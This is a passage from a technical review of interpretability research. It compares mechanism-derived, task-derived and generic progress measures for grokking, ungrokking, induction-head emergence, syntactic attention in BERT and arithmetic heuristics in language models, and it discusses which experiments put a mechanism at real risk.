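Theorists have also started to derive the representations from the training process. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies this for arbitrary finite groups. *Sequential Group Composition* analyses how representations emerge in a two-layer network that starts from vanishingly small weights and whose neurons have polynomial outputs instead of ReLU. In its solution, the matrices describing each neuron have rank 1, so each matrix is built from two vectors. The paper describes this as essentially equivalent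 to the main claim of Wu and colleagues, who had found the same structure by examining trained networks.

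## Do measures that assume no mechanism track training just as well?

In the main run on modular addition, the sum of squared weights began to fall when excluded loss began to rise. Nanda and colleagues noted that the size of the weights had an inflection point at each of the three phases. Computing this sum doesn't require knowing how the network adds. If such measures generally move as early as excluded loss does, then early movement can't be the reason for deriving a measure from a mechanism.

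Measures differ in what their designer needs to know. A mechanism-derived measure requires a hypothesis about how the network computes its answers, such as a list of key frequencies. A task-derived measure requires only the correct rule, for example that the answer depends on a + b. The Fourier gap in sparse parity is task-derived because it refers to the relevant bits, not to any finished circuit. A generic measure, such as the size of the weights, requires neither a hypothesis about the mechanism nor the correct rule.

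### How much of the hidden activity depends on a + b?

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, asked whether a network can keep learning while its training loss stays nearly flat. They used a task-derived measure called the Fourier fraction. To compute it, one averages each neuron's output over all pairs with the same sum, then divides the variance of these averages by the total variance of the outputs:

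$$A_H = \frac{\text{variance that depends only on } a+b}{\text{total variance}}$$

Both variances are added up over the neurons. The fraction is 1 if every neuron's output depends only on the sum, whichever frequencies the network uses and however it combines them.

The main experiment used 20 networks, each with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, trained on 80% of the pairs for addition modulo 31. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used separate development runs to choose the settings and a training window from update 4,500 to 12,000. They fixed both before drawing the 20 new sets of starting weights and training pairs. In every run, the network answered every training question correctly throughout the window, and its training loss varied by less than 8%. The Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12, while accuracy on unseen questions rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

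The fraction can be well below 1 even in an ideal network, so 0.12 is not as low as it sounds. In a perceptron like Gromov's, where each neuron squares the sum of two waves, only 2/5 of the variance depends on a + b.

Most of the sixfold rise in the fraction came from the disappearance of other activity, much as in the cleanup phase of the original experiment. The part of the activity that depends on the sum grew by only 22% to 31%, while the total variance fell to about a fifth of its value at the start of the window. If the sum-dependent part had grown and nothing else had changed, the fraction would have reached only about 0.024.

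Between 25% and 39% of the rise came while the networks still got fewer than 6% of unseen questions right, but a generic measure gave a clearer early warning. Every 500 updates, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a new output layer to the hidden activity, using only the training pairs, and tested it on unseen ones. The refitted layer reached 90% accuracy by update 6,500 in every run, while the networks themselves reached it between updates 9,631 and 11,665.

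A task-derived measure should improve under any mechanism that solves the task. Whether a network uses the clock, the pizza or approximate remainders, its answers must depend on a + b, so its hidden activity must carry information about the sum. A rising Fourier fraction is therefore poor evidence for one of these mechanisms over another.

A high Fourier fraction isn't perfect evidence against memorization either, because averaging over pairs with the same sum can extend stored answers to unseen pairs. Suppose each neuron fires only for the stored pairs with one particular sum. The Fourier fraction would then be roughly the share of the table that the network has stored, or about 0.8 if 80% of the pairs are in the training set. (This calculation is not from the paper.) A network with one hidden layer can't easily contain such neurons, because each neuron only adds a number that depends on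 a to a number that depends on b, but a deeper network could.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's one-block transformers avoid this problem. They were trained on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 113, so a memorizing network of this kind would score about 0.2. The fraction in the vector that feeds the transformers' output layer rose by 0.78 to 0.83.

### When the right rule gives little warning

Knowing the correct rule does not guarantee an early signal. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Yiming Lin and Yuxuan Wang derived restricted and excluded loss for the checkerboard task directly from its rule, which is whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity.

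In the four runs examined, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the entire plateau and started to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. That is very little warning, since in one example run the network had fitted its training data by epoch 375 but did not reach 95% test accuracy until around epoch 9,600. Excluded loss kept falling until around the time the network generalized, and the share of activity in the last hidden layer that followed the checkerboard was close to zero until then.

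Lin and Wang did find an earlier change by intervening on training. They resumed training from a saved checkpoint with weight decay raised or lowered by at most 0.25 from its usual value of 5.0, then returned it to 5.0 after 500 epochs and kept training. They repeated this with ten different adjustments to weight decay, from checkpoints 25 epochs apart, and recorded how much sooner or later each copy of the network generalized.

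Early in the plateau, the size and direction of the change in weight decay had no consistent relationship with the delay. Later, larger increases made the network generalize sooner, and larger decreases made it generalize later. In the parity task, this pattern appeared roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%. That milestone is later than the one used for restricted loss, but the difference is still thousands of epochs. The overall size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its starting level during the plateau, so the generic measure that worked for the original addition network would have missed this shift.

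The study produced 239,260 perturbed copies from 70 baseline runs: 30 on this parity task, 24 on sparse parity and 16 on modular addition. For this parity task, Lin and Wang screened 1,000 runs, found 105 that met the selection criteria, and used the first 30. The criteria required a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs and a fast rise in test accuracy, which may have favoured runs in which restricted loss also moves late. Lin and Wang did not select among the modular addition runs, but they report restricted loss only for the parity task, so their results don't compare the two approaches on modular addition, the task for which restricted loss was designed.

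The intervention also can't replace an ordinary progress measure, because its result depends on when the perturbed copies eventually generalize, and each parity run required about 2,700 copies. It shows that the network's response to weight decay has changed, but not which part of the network is responsible.

### Representation and readout

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) wanted measures that would work on any classification task. They divided each network into a representation, which is everything up to the last layer, and a readout, which is the final linear map from the representation to logits.

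Their main measure of the representation is its critical dimension. Suppose we project the representations of all the inputs onto a random set of directions. The critical dimension is the smallest number of directions for which the classes remain linearly separable at least half the time. A small value means the classes are easy to tell apart even after the projection discards most of the information.

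In modular addition, permutation multiplication and sparse parity, the critical dimension began to fall well before the networks generalized. Averaged over three seeds, 20% to 80% of its total fall on training data came before generalization began, as did 5% to 50% of its fall on test data. The test figures are more useful here, because a network has to separate its training examples to memorize them. Both ranges include the fall before training accuracy reached 100%, so they overstate how much changed during the plateau that followed.

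To study the readout, Chou and colleagues compared the similarity between examples in the representation with the similarity between their labels. The match was closer for training examples than for test examples. This gap was typically largest after the network had fitted its training data but before it generalized, and it was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok. They concluded that the representation improves gradually while the readout favours the training examples.

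This evidence for gradual learning doesn't rely on Fourier waves, but it also doesn't identify what the network learned. Chou and colleagues found that two of their geometric measures moved in opposite directions in transformers and in simpler networks, and suggest the measures could help identify algorithms. However, two architectures may arrange their representations differently and still carry out the same algorithm. Applying the measures to networks already classified as clocks or pizzas would be a better test.

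### Measures for images and text

Generic measures are most attractive where nobody knows the mechanism. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, studied a small network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and tracked three quantities:

- activation sparsity, the share of neuron outputs below a threshold;
- absolute weight entropy, which is $-\sum |w|\log|w|$ over the weights in a layer;
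- approximate local circuit complexity, which is how much the output probabilities change when one sets a random 10% of a layer's weights to zero.

Golechha also added a term to the loss that pushed the weights to grow. The network still grokked as its weight norm increased, so grokking does not require the norm to shrink. Activation sparsity levelled off just before generalization. Weight entropy did not change while the network was overfitting and dropped as it generalized, so it tracked the transition but did not predict it. Results for film reviews, using a different architecture, are limited.

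The entropy measure is hard to interpret. Each weight contributes most when its absolute value is about 0.37, so the measure falls when a weight grows above that value or shrinks below it. A drop may therefore reflect a change in the size of the weights rather than the concentration on a few important weights that Golechha had in mind.

The task itself may be a poor example of hidden progress. Golechha used few images and unusually large starting weights, a setup from earlier work that Chou and colleagues re-examined. They found that the representation got worse before the delayed improvement. Accuracy fell even with the best linear readout they could fit, and the critical dimension rose. With ordinary starting weights and more data, the delay disappeared. Golechha's measures may therefore track recovery from a bad start rather than the gradual growth of a circuit during a plateau.

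*Less is More* (2025) reports a clearer contrast between successful and unsuccessful runs. The researchers trained networks on addition modulo 197, using 10% to 50% of the pairs, and estimated how many dimensions the representations of training examples occupy locally. This local dimension rose in the first few thousand steps of every run, then dropped substantially in the runs that grokked. The measure is practical because it needs no test data, but any learned rule that simplifies the representations could produce the same drop.

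Spectral entropy is another candidate measure that assumes no mechanism. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes an experiment that separates a fall in this entropy from growth in the weight norm, and concludes that the entropy is the more direct cause of the delay in generalisation. Even if that is right, several mechanisms can share the same cause of delay.

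### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient has more theory behind it. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that relates a model's complexity to the geometry of its low-loss weight settings. When a checkpoint is at a local minimum of the loss, the nearby weight settings with loss within $\varepsilon$ of the checkpoint's form a region whose volume shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient.

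If the loss rises quadratically in $d$ directions and is flat in all the others, the coefficient $\lambda$ is $d/2$. A network whose loss depends on fewer precise settings has a lower coefficient, so one might expect the coefficient to fall when the network replaces thousands of stored answers with a compact rule.

Researchers estimate it by sampling weights near the checkpoint:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,(\text{average loss of the samples} - \text{loss at the checkpoint})$$

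$n$ is the number of training examples, and $\beta$ helps control how far the samples can move from the checkpoint. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) applies this estimate to 100 checkpoints from one network learning addition modulo 53. The researchers set $n\beta$ to 2, so the estimate is twice the average increase in loss. They drew 500 samples for each estimate and chose their settings with a grid search. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the same theory to grokking.

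Choosing these settings takes as much care as choosing the key frequencies. Since the coefficient is a single number for the whole network, it can't distinguish between two mechanisms of similar complexity. It could still help check the claim that the network has moved to a simpler solution.

### Are mechanism-derived measures unnecessarily complicated?

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, argue that existing progress measures describe properties of networks with small weights but don't prove that small weights require those properties. They call the Fourier approach "overly complex and impractical". In their view, it works because it indirectly detects uniformity, meaning that weight decay has spread the numbers' embeddings evenly. They propose a simpler measure, the main embedding diff (MED), which is the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive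 numbers:

$$\text{MED} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=0}^{p-1}\|\phi(i+1)-\phi(i)\|$$

where $\phi(i)$ is the embedding of $i$ and $\phi(p) = \phi(0)$. They plot it for addition with four moduli from 47 to 379, and it changes at nearly the same time as test loss. That makes it a convenient indicator when no test data are available, but not an early one.

MED is also poorly suited to tracking the Fourier mechanism. Placing consecutive numbers close together does not help a network do modular addition. Multiplying every number by 2 modulo 113 keeps correct sums correct, but turns the consecutive numbers 7 and 8 into 14 and 16. If the embedding consisted of equal-sized circles at the original network's five key frequencies, consecutive numbers would be about 18% further apart than unrelated vectors of the same length (this calculation is not from the paper). If MED fell in such a network, it would probably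 be because the whole embedding had shrunk, since halving every embedding halves MED. Dividing MED by the average embedding length would remove this effect.

Gu and colleagues' own experiments show more directly that MED can fail to track generalization. In transformers with more layers, MED kept falling while test accuracy fluctuated sharply. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that deeper networks divide the embedding space into smaller regions.

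They also argue that the arrangement of the training set limits test accuracy, however uniform the embeddings are. They removed a block of pairs from the table for addition modulo 97 and trained on 30% of the rest. When they removed all pairs in which both numbers were at most 60, accuracy peaked at 57%. But removing the block also reduced the training set from 30% of the whole table to about 18%, and the original addition networks did not grok with 20%. The experiment would need training sets of equal size to separate the effect of arrangement from that of quantity.

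It is fair to criticize restricted and excluded loss for not explaining why training favours one solution over another, and their curves don't establish a causal theory of grokking. But a measure can be evidence about what a network computes without explaining why training produced that computation. Excluded loss, for example, doesn't assume that weight decay forces the key frequencies to exist. Gu and colleagues compare MED with test loss and accuracy, but not with excluded loss on the same runs, so their plots don't show that MED, the simpler measure, can replace excluded loss.

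### What a mechanism adds

A mechanism-derived measure can identify which component is changing. A rise in excluded loss points to particular frequencies, but we can't tell from a drop in critical dimension or weight size what to delete.

A measure derived from a mechanism can also fail informatively. The networks trained on subtraction did badly with only their key frequencies, which showed that the Fourier account was missing something specific. Failure is harder to define for a generic measure. For instance, a network may have learned a compact rule even if its weight norm doesn't fall, as in Golechha's modified experiment.

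Knowledge of the mechanism can sometimes make a measure rise earlier too. The refitted output layer had led the simpler networks, but in Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's one-block transformers it reached 50% accuracy later than the network in all ten runs for addition modulo 113, by a median of 1,200 updates. The refit weighted all 56 frequencies equally, but these transformers relied on only a few. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan kept only the eight frequencies that were strongest on the training pairs, the refit reached 50% accuracy before the network in every run, by a median of 700 updates. They chose these frequencies without using the finished network or the test data.

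This is good evidence that it helps to know the network uses only a few frequencies, but the advantage would be the same whether the network used the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

### A fair comparison

Most studies compute their own measure on their own runs and compare it with test performance. It would be better to compute excluded loss, the Fourier fraction and several generic measures on the same checkpoints. The runs should vary in seed, weight decay and the fraction of data used for training, and some should never generalize.

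The researchers would then choose in advance what to predict. For example, they could use the checkpoints up to 1,000 epochs after memorization to predict when, if ever, test accuracy will first reach 50%. Using only development runs, they would fit one forecasting rule to the generic measures and another to those measures plus excluded loss. They would then test both rules on new runs, along with a simple baseline that uses only elapsed time and the size of the weights. To keep the test fair, they would have to compute excluded loss using frequencies chosen from the early checkpoints.

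If excluded loss didn't reduce the error, there would be little reason to use it for forecasting. It might still be better at predicting which components the finished network will need, so the researchers should score that separately. They could predict which frequencies the network can't lose without ruining its accuracy, then finish training it and delete those frequencies to test the prediction.

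In their work on addition modulo 23, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fixed each criterion before the runs that tested it, so the failed prediction counts as a result along with the successful one. They first predicted that networks would reach 90% accuracy on unseen questions without a decrease in training loss along the way, and required at least 18 of 20 new runs to meet the full set of conditions. Only 10 did. They then registered a weaker prediction, which covered the rise to 50% accuracy, and all 20 runs in a fresh set passed.

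## Which predictions about training have put a mechanism at real risk?

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan predicted how certain curves would look in an ordinary training run. A hypothesis is at greater risk when researchers use it to predict what will happen if they change the training itself, for example by removing most of the data or holding one component fixed. A rival explanation that matches an ordinary curve is less likely to also match the response to an unusual change.

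The original control without weight decay and Lin and Wang's small adjustments to weight decay in the parity task were both changes of this kind, but neither tested one algorithm against another. It helps to ask, for each experiment below, who would have predicted a different result.

### Why the general rule can be cheaper

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, try to explain why a network that already answers every training question correctly would switch from stored answers to a general rule. In their account, larger logits lower the training loss, but weight decay shrinks the weights that produce them. Training therefore favors more efficient circuits, meaning those that produce larger logits from weights of the same size.

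Suppose a circuit needs weights of overall size $P$ to give the right answer a logit of 1. In a plain ReLU network with $\kappa$ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the logits by $c^\kappa$, so a logit of $m$ takes weights of size $P m^{1/\kappa}$. With weight decay of strength $\alpha$, the circuit then costs

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}P^2 m^{2/\kappa}$$

For the same logit, the memorizing circuit's weight decay penalty is $(P_{\text{mem}}/P_{\text{gen}})^2$ times the generalizing circuit's. Neither $\alpha$ nor $m$ appears in this ratio, so stronger weight decay increases both penalties without changing which is smaller.

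The size of the training set does change it, as Nanda and colleagues had suspected. $P_{\text{mem}}$, the value for storing answers, grows with almost every new training question, while $P_{\text{gen}}$, the value for the rule, stays the same. $P_{\text{mem}}$ should therefore be smaller than $P_{\text{gen}}$ for a handful of questions and larger for thousands. The two are equal at a critical dataset size in between.

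Varma and colleagues also assume that networks learn the generalizing circuit more slowly, which would explain why memorization comes first, and they cite Nanda and colleagues' progress measures in support. In a small simulation that replaced the circuits with two lookup tables, grokking disappeared if either assumption failed. Test loss never fell when the generalizing table was the less efficient one, and it fell along with training loss when both tables were equally quick to learn.

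They also measured how large the weights in real networks had to be to produce a given logit. To get networks that could only memorize, they trained on random answers. To get networks that only generalized, they used large training sets and checked that terms of the form $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ made up over 95% of the size of the logits. As predicted, the memorizing networks needed larger weights for the same logit as the training set grew, and the generalizing networks did not. An ideal pizza network would have failed the 95% check, because these terms make up only about 90% of the size of its logits (a figure not from the paper). The result for generalizing networks therefore applies to networks whose logits follow the clock formula.

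### Ungrokking

The critical size implies that a network that has grokked should go back to memorizing if it is trained further on a subset of its data smaller than that size, even though it already answers every remaining question correctly. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They also predicted that final test accuracy would drop sharply as the subset shrank past the critical size, and that this accuracy would not depend on the strength of weight decay.

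They trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113, then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds at each of seven sizes. Training accuracy stayed at 100%. Accuracy on the removed pairs collapsed with the smallest subsets and settled at an intermediate level with mid-sized ones. Varying weight decay left the curve of final accuracy against subset size almost unchanged. They also found this loss of accuracy, called ungrokking, on other modular arithmetic and permutation tasks, and for most of them the subset size at which it occurred again did not depend on weight decay.

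Several other explanations would have led us to expect a different result. If small training sets prevent grokking because they contain too little information to determine the rule, a network that already has the rule should keep it. Random wandering of the kind Millidge described is also a poor explanation because, as in the original run, there was no sampling noise to drive it.

Ordinary forgetting is a closer alternative, but it doesn't explain why the threshold was sharp or why weight decay made no difference. Networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, and these networks saw no new examples. The slow drift that Boursier and colleagues analysed would probably also have produced ungrokking, because it moves the weights towards the smallest ones that fit the data. It is more a mathematical version of the same idea than a competing explanation.

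### Semi-grokking

The fourth prediction was much safer because the theory allowed two outcomes near the critical size. Training could settle on one circuit or on a mixture of the two. With a mixture, test accuracy should rise late but stop partway, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained ten networks at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least 6 of the 200 networks clearly ended in semi-grokking, including one with a test accuracy of 83%.

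Other runs stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. One network trained on 1,532 pairs stayed near 55% for about 10 million epochs and reached 100% at around epoch 18 million. The original study's networks had failed to generalize within 40,000 epochs when trained on 20% of the pairs (about 2,550), so they may just have needed more time.

The cost formula shows why the theory allowed both outcomes. Suppose the two circuits use separate weights, and the rule contributes $g$ to the logit while stored answers contribute $m-g$. The total cost is

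$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(P_{\text{gen}}^2\, g^{2/\kappa} + P_{\text{mem}}^2\,(m-g)^{2/\kappa}\right)$$

If $\kappa$ is below 2, a mixture of the rule and the stored answers is most efficient. At $\kappa = 1.2$, the value in the simulation, the rule's share is $(P_{\text{mem}}/P_{\text{gen}})^3$ times that of the stored answers, so a rule that is twice as efficient contributes eight times as much. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit contributes everything. The paper proves that either outcome can occur, depending on $\kappa$, but this worked version is not from the paper. Because $\kappa$ counts layers, and transformers have more than two layers of weights, the theory, read literally, would have ruled out semi-grokking in them. Transformers don't scale as cleanly as plain networks, so the literal reading may be wrong, but 200 runs without semi-grokking would still not have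 refuted the theory.

The measured thresholds are a bigger problem. Some networks that ungrokked ended with about 70% test accuracy after further training on subsets of 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to end with the same accuracy. If the outcome depended only on the weight norm each circuit needs, the starting point should make no difference. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. They also acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because networks can grok without weight decay, as Gromov's did.

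Ungrokking is good evidence that relative efficiency helps determine whether a network generalizes or memorizes, but it is almost no evidence about how the generalizing circuit works. The prediction requires only a rule whose efficiency doesn't fall as the training set grows, and the clock, pizza and approximate-remainder algorithms all qualify. Similarly, ungrokking on permutation tasks didn't depend on whether the networks multiply matrices or match cosets.

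To get evidence about the algorithm, researchers would have to calculate $P_{\text{gen}}$ and derive a critical size for each of two candidate algorithms in the same architecture. The two predictions would need to be far apart, because the measured threshold varies by a factor of two with the starting point.

### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or part of a word). If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" comes up again, the head raises the logit for "Lovelace". This requires each position in the text to carry a record of the token before it. In an ordinary transformer, a head in an earlier layer writes that record.

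Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads, including those that match similar as well as identical tokens, might account for most in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning here means that a model predicts later tokens better because it can use earlier ones. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text.

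In models with at least two layers, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

The coincidence in timing held across dozens of models, but Olsson and colleagues point out that the models might be learning to combine layers in general at that point. This would make induction heads possible, along with other mechanisms that account for most of the in-context learning. The researchers also had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, which makes the coincidence less surprising.

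They tested the hypothesis by changing the architecture. Every position $j$ in a text has a key $k_j$, a vector that attention heads use to decide whether to attend to it. In the modified models, each head could blend the key with the one before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

where $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. The blended key contains the record of the previous token, so a single layer is enough for an induction head. If induction heads are responsible for the jump, it should now occur in one-layer models, and perhaps earlier in deeper ones. Both happened.

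If the rival explanation were right, the one-layer models would show no jump, since they have no layers to combine. The experiment therefore shows that small models can make the jump without learning to combine layers. Other mechanisms that use the previous token could still explain the jump, because blended keys would help them too. The modified one-layer models also can't be using the usual circuit of two heads in different layers, so the result supports the claim about what induction heads contribute more than the claim about how ordinary models build them.

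Ablations provide some of the missing evidence. In small models made only of attention layers, removing induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, and they note that the architectural change had less effect in larger models. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, but that other mechanisms may also contribute in large models.

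### Holding parts of the computation fixed

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, asked why induction heads appear so suddenly. They trained small transformers with two attention layers on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image, which showed the same handwritten character as one of the first two. The network had to output the matching image's label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network could not memorize each character's label. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a while, as the networks chose between the two labels at random, and then rose quickly to 99.99%.

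They suspected that several parts of the circuit had to develop together. A simplified version of their toy model shows how this can delay learning. Suppose a network has to make the product of three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ equal to 1, with a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Training changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc)$$

If all three start at 0.1, this rate is only about 0.01, because $a$ is of little use until $b$ and $c$ have grown. The product takes about 9 units of time to reach 0.5. If we hold $b$ and $c$ at 1 from the start, the rate becomes $1-a$, the loss falls exponentially without a plateau, and the product reaches 0.5 after only 0.6 units. (The numbers are not from the paper, which uses vectors.)

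Singh and colleagues did the equivalent in their transformers, using a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they replaced the output of some steps with what a perfect induction circuit would produce and let the network learn the rest.

| What they held at its ideal form | How the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop in loss lasting about 200,000 iterations |
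| Attention to the previous token | Similar plateau and drop |
| The whole first layer | Sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Finding the matching image | Smooth exponential fall |
| The first layer and copying | Nearly exponential fall |

They concluded that three interacting parts set the timing: the first layer, the matching step in the second layer, and copying the label. Most earlier work had assumed copying was easy and concentrated on matching. If copying were easy, giving the model that step ready-made should have changed little, but it made learning much faster.

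The parts also responded differently to changes in the data. Increasing the number of characters slowed matching but not copying, while increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the full circuit, so its timing alone would not have shown which part had slowed.

The grouping into three parts came out of the experiments, so the experiments test the assumption that copying is easy better than they test whether there are three parts. Clamping can also cause problems. Fixing the first layer's weights to those of a trained network helped much more when both networks had started from the same random weights, so the researchers fixed the outputs of each step instead. When they forced every first-layer head to attend to the previous token, learning became very slow, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying.

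These experiments also show a weakness in progress measures. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from ordinary training, gave each a perfect matching step, and computed the loss. That loss measures how well the network can copy, much as restricted loss measures how well a network's key frequencies work. The loss curve had a plateau and a sudden drop, but networks trained with perfect matching from the start learned to copy smoothly.

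The example with three numbers behaves the same way. In ordinary training, $a$ is only 0.2 after 5 units of time, then climbs to 0.8 in about 4 more, because $b$ and $c$ slow its growth. A progress measure that sets $b$ and $c$ to their perfect values at each checkpoint still shows this late climb. The shape of a progress curve therefore depends on what else the network is learning at the same time, so it is a poor guide to how the component would develop by itself.

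Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived a more specific prediction about timing. For a minimal task and a modified transformer, they proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and observed that only three of those dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. Their analysis of these three implies that, for long contexts, the time until the head emerges grows approximately with the square of the context length.

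A growth rate is a riskier prediction than a sudden drop, because many accounts of induction heads would allow the drop but imply a different rate, or none. Testing the rate in ordinary language models, which Muşat and colleagues' proof does not cover, would be especially informative. Their three dimensions may not correspond to the three parts found by Singh and colleagues, who used a different task and divided the computation rather than the weights.

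### Suppressing attention to syntax

A masked language model is trained to fill in words that have been hidden from a text. Some of its attention heads come to focus on grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Earlier researchers had shown that removing such heads from a trained model does more damage than removing others. But a trained model might rely on a component that it didn't need in order to learn.

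Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied the question in BERT, a masked language model. They measured how accurately one could reconstruct the grammatical links in a sentence from the model's attention alone. This score rose abruptly as the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards, the model improved on BLiMP, which tests whether a model scores a grammatical sentence above a similar ungrammatical one. Across random seeds, however, models with more syntactic attention weren't better at BLiMP, so the correlational evidence was mixed.

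They then added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

The sum runs over grammatically linked pairs of words, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between the two words in a pair. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. The models were trained further on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

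| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE score | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention hurt grammar in particular, which shouldn't have happened if syntactic attention were just a side effect of training. General damage isn't enough to explain the drop in grammatical accuracy, because the model with promoted syntactic attention had an even worse loss and GLUE score than the suppressed model, yet its accuracy on BLiMP was normal.

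Guessing gives 50% on BLiMP, and the suppressed model kept about 70% of the normal model's advantage over guessing, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar is too strong. The penalty may also have done more than remove syntax, because grammatically linked words are often close together and informative for other reasons. A good control would penalize attention to words that are equally close and useful for prediction but have no grammatical link.

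The suppressed models also improved earlier at first, with their own drop in loss at around step 6,000. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that syntactic attention competes with another strategy, so suppressing it briefly might help. The best suppressed model ended with a loss of 1.75 instead of 1.77. This only weakly supports competition, because they chose the 3,000-step version for having the lowest loss, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

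### Arithmetic in a language model

Few researchers can afford to retrain a large language model to test a mechanism, so they usually have to work with saved checkpoints. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models answer questions such as "226 − 68 =" by combining simple heuristics that each help a little and together single out the answer. In Llama3-8B, for example, one neuron responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits for numbers in that range.

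About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, in the middle and later layers were enough for accurate arithmetic, and 91% of these neurons could be classified as heuristics of a recognizable type. The heuristic account predicts which neurons matter for a question from the question's numbers and correct answer. As predicted, removing those neurons reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated heuristics.

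Nikankin and colleagues repeated this test on checkpoints of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000 to step 143,000, to see whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism. If the model had first relied on something else, such as stored answers, removing the heuristics should have done less damage early on. Instead, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. On average, the heuristic neurons that remained at the end of training accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution at earlier checkpoints.

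This is better evidence than a rising curve, because the prediction is about particular questions and could have failed at any checkpoint. It rules out an unrelated main mechanism from step 23,000 onwards. But that was the first checkpoint at which the model was good at arithmetic, so a different mechanism could have formed and disappeared before then.

Some of the same neurons can also be described in terms of Fourier waves. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave that repeats every two numbers, so removing the neuron removes both the heuristic and the wave. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features play a role but consider them only part of the mechanism.

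One of their hypotheses was that the model might get questions wrong because too few heuristics applied. This failed, since wrongly answered questions had more matching neurons on average than correctly answered ones. They then found that the neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower for wrongly answered questions. The account allowed for either explanation of errors, so the failure was little evidence against it.

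Changing the training data would be a more demanding test. Researchers could train a smaller model on arithmetic data that leaves out every subtraction problem with a result between 150 and 180. If the model depends on heuristics for ranges of results, it should do especially badly on those problems. If it has learned a general subtraction procedure, it should do about as well on them as on other subtraction problems, as long as it has seen those numbers in other contexts.

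### The cases compared

Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability research to produce falsifiable and reproducible claims. The experiments above differ widely in how falsifiable their claims are. The column on whether the prediction came first relies on the researchers' own accounts.

| Study | Prediction | Fixed before the result? | Intervention | Rival excluded | Rival left standing |
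|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues, ungrokking | Below a critical size, the network returns to memorizing, whatever the weight decay | Yes | Remove training data after grokking | Small datasets only lack information; forgetting caused by new examples | Any generalizing algorithm whose cost doesn't grow with the data |
| Varma and colleagues, semi-grokking | Near the critical size, accuracy may rise only partway | Yes, but the theory allowed either outcome | Train near the critical size | Only one circuit can ever win | Same as for ungrokking |
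| Olsson and colleagues | Blended keys bring the jump to one-layer models | Yes | Change the architecture | The jump requires combining layers | Other mechanisms that use the previous token |
| Singh and colleagues | A part learned in isolation has no plateau | The expected shape, but not the list of parts | Hold steps at their ideal form | Copying is too easy to affect the timing | Other ways of dividing up the circuit |
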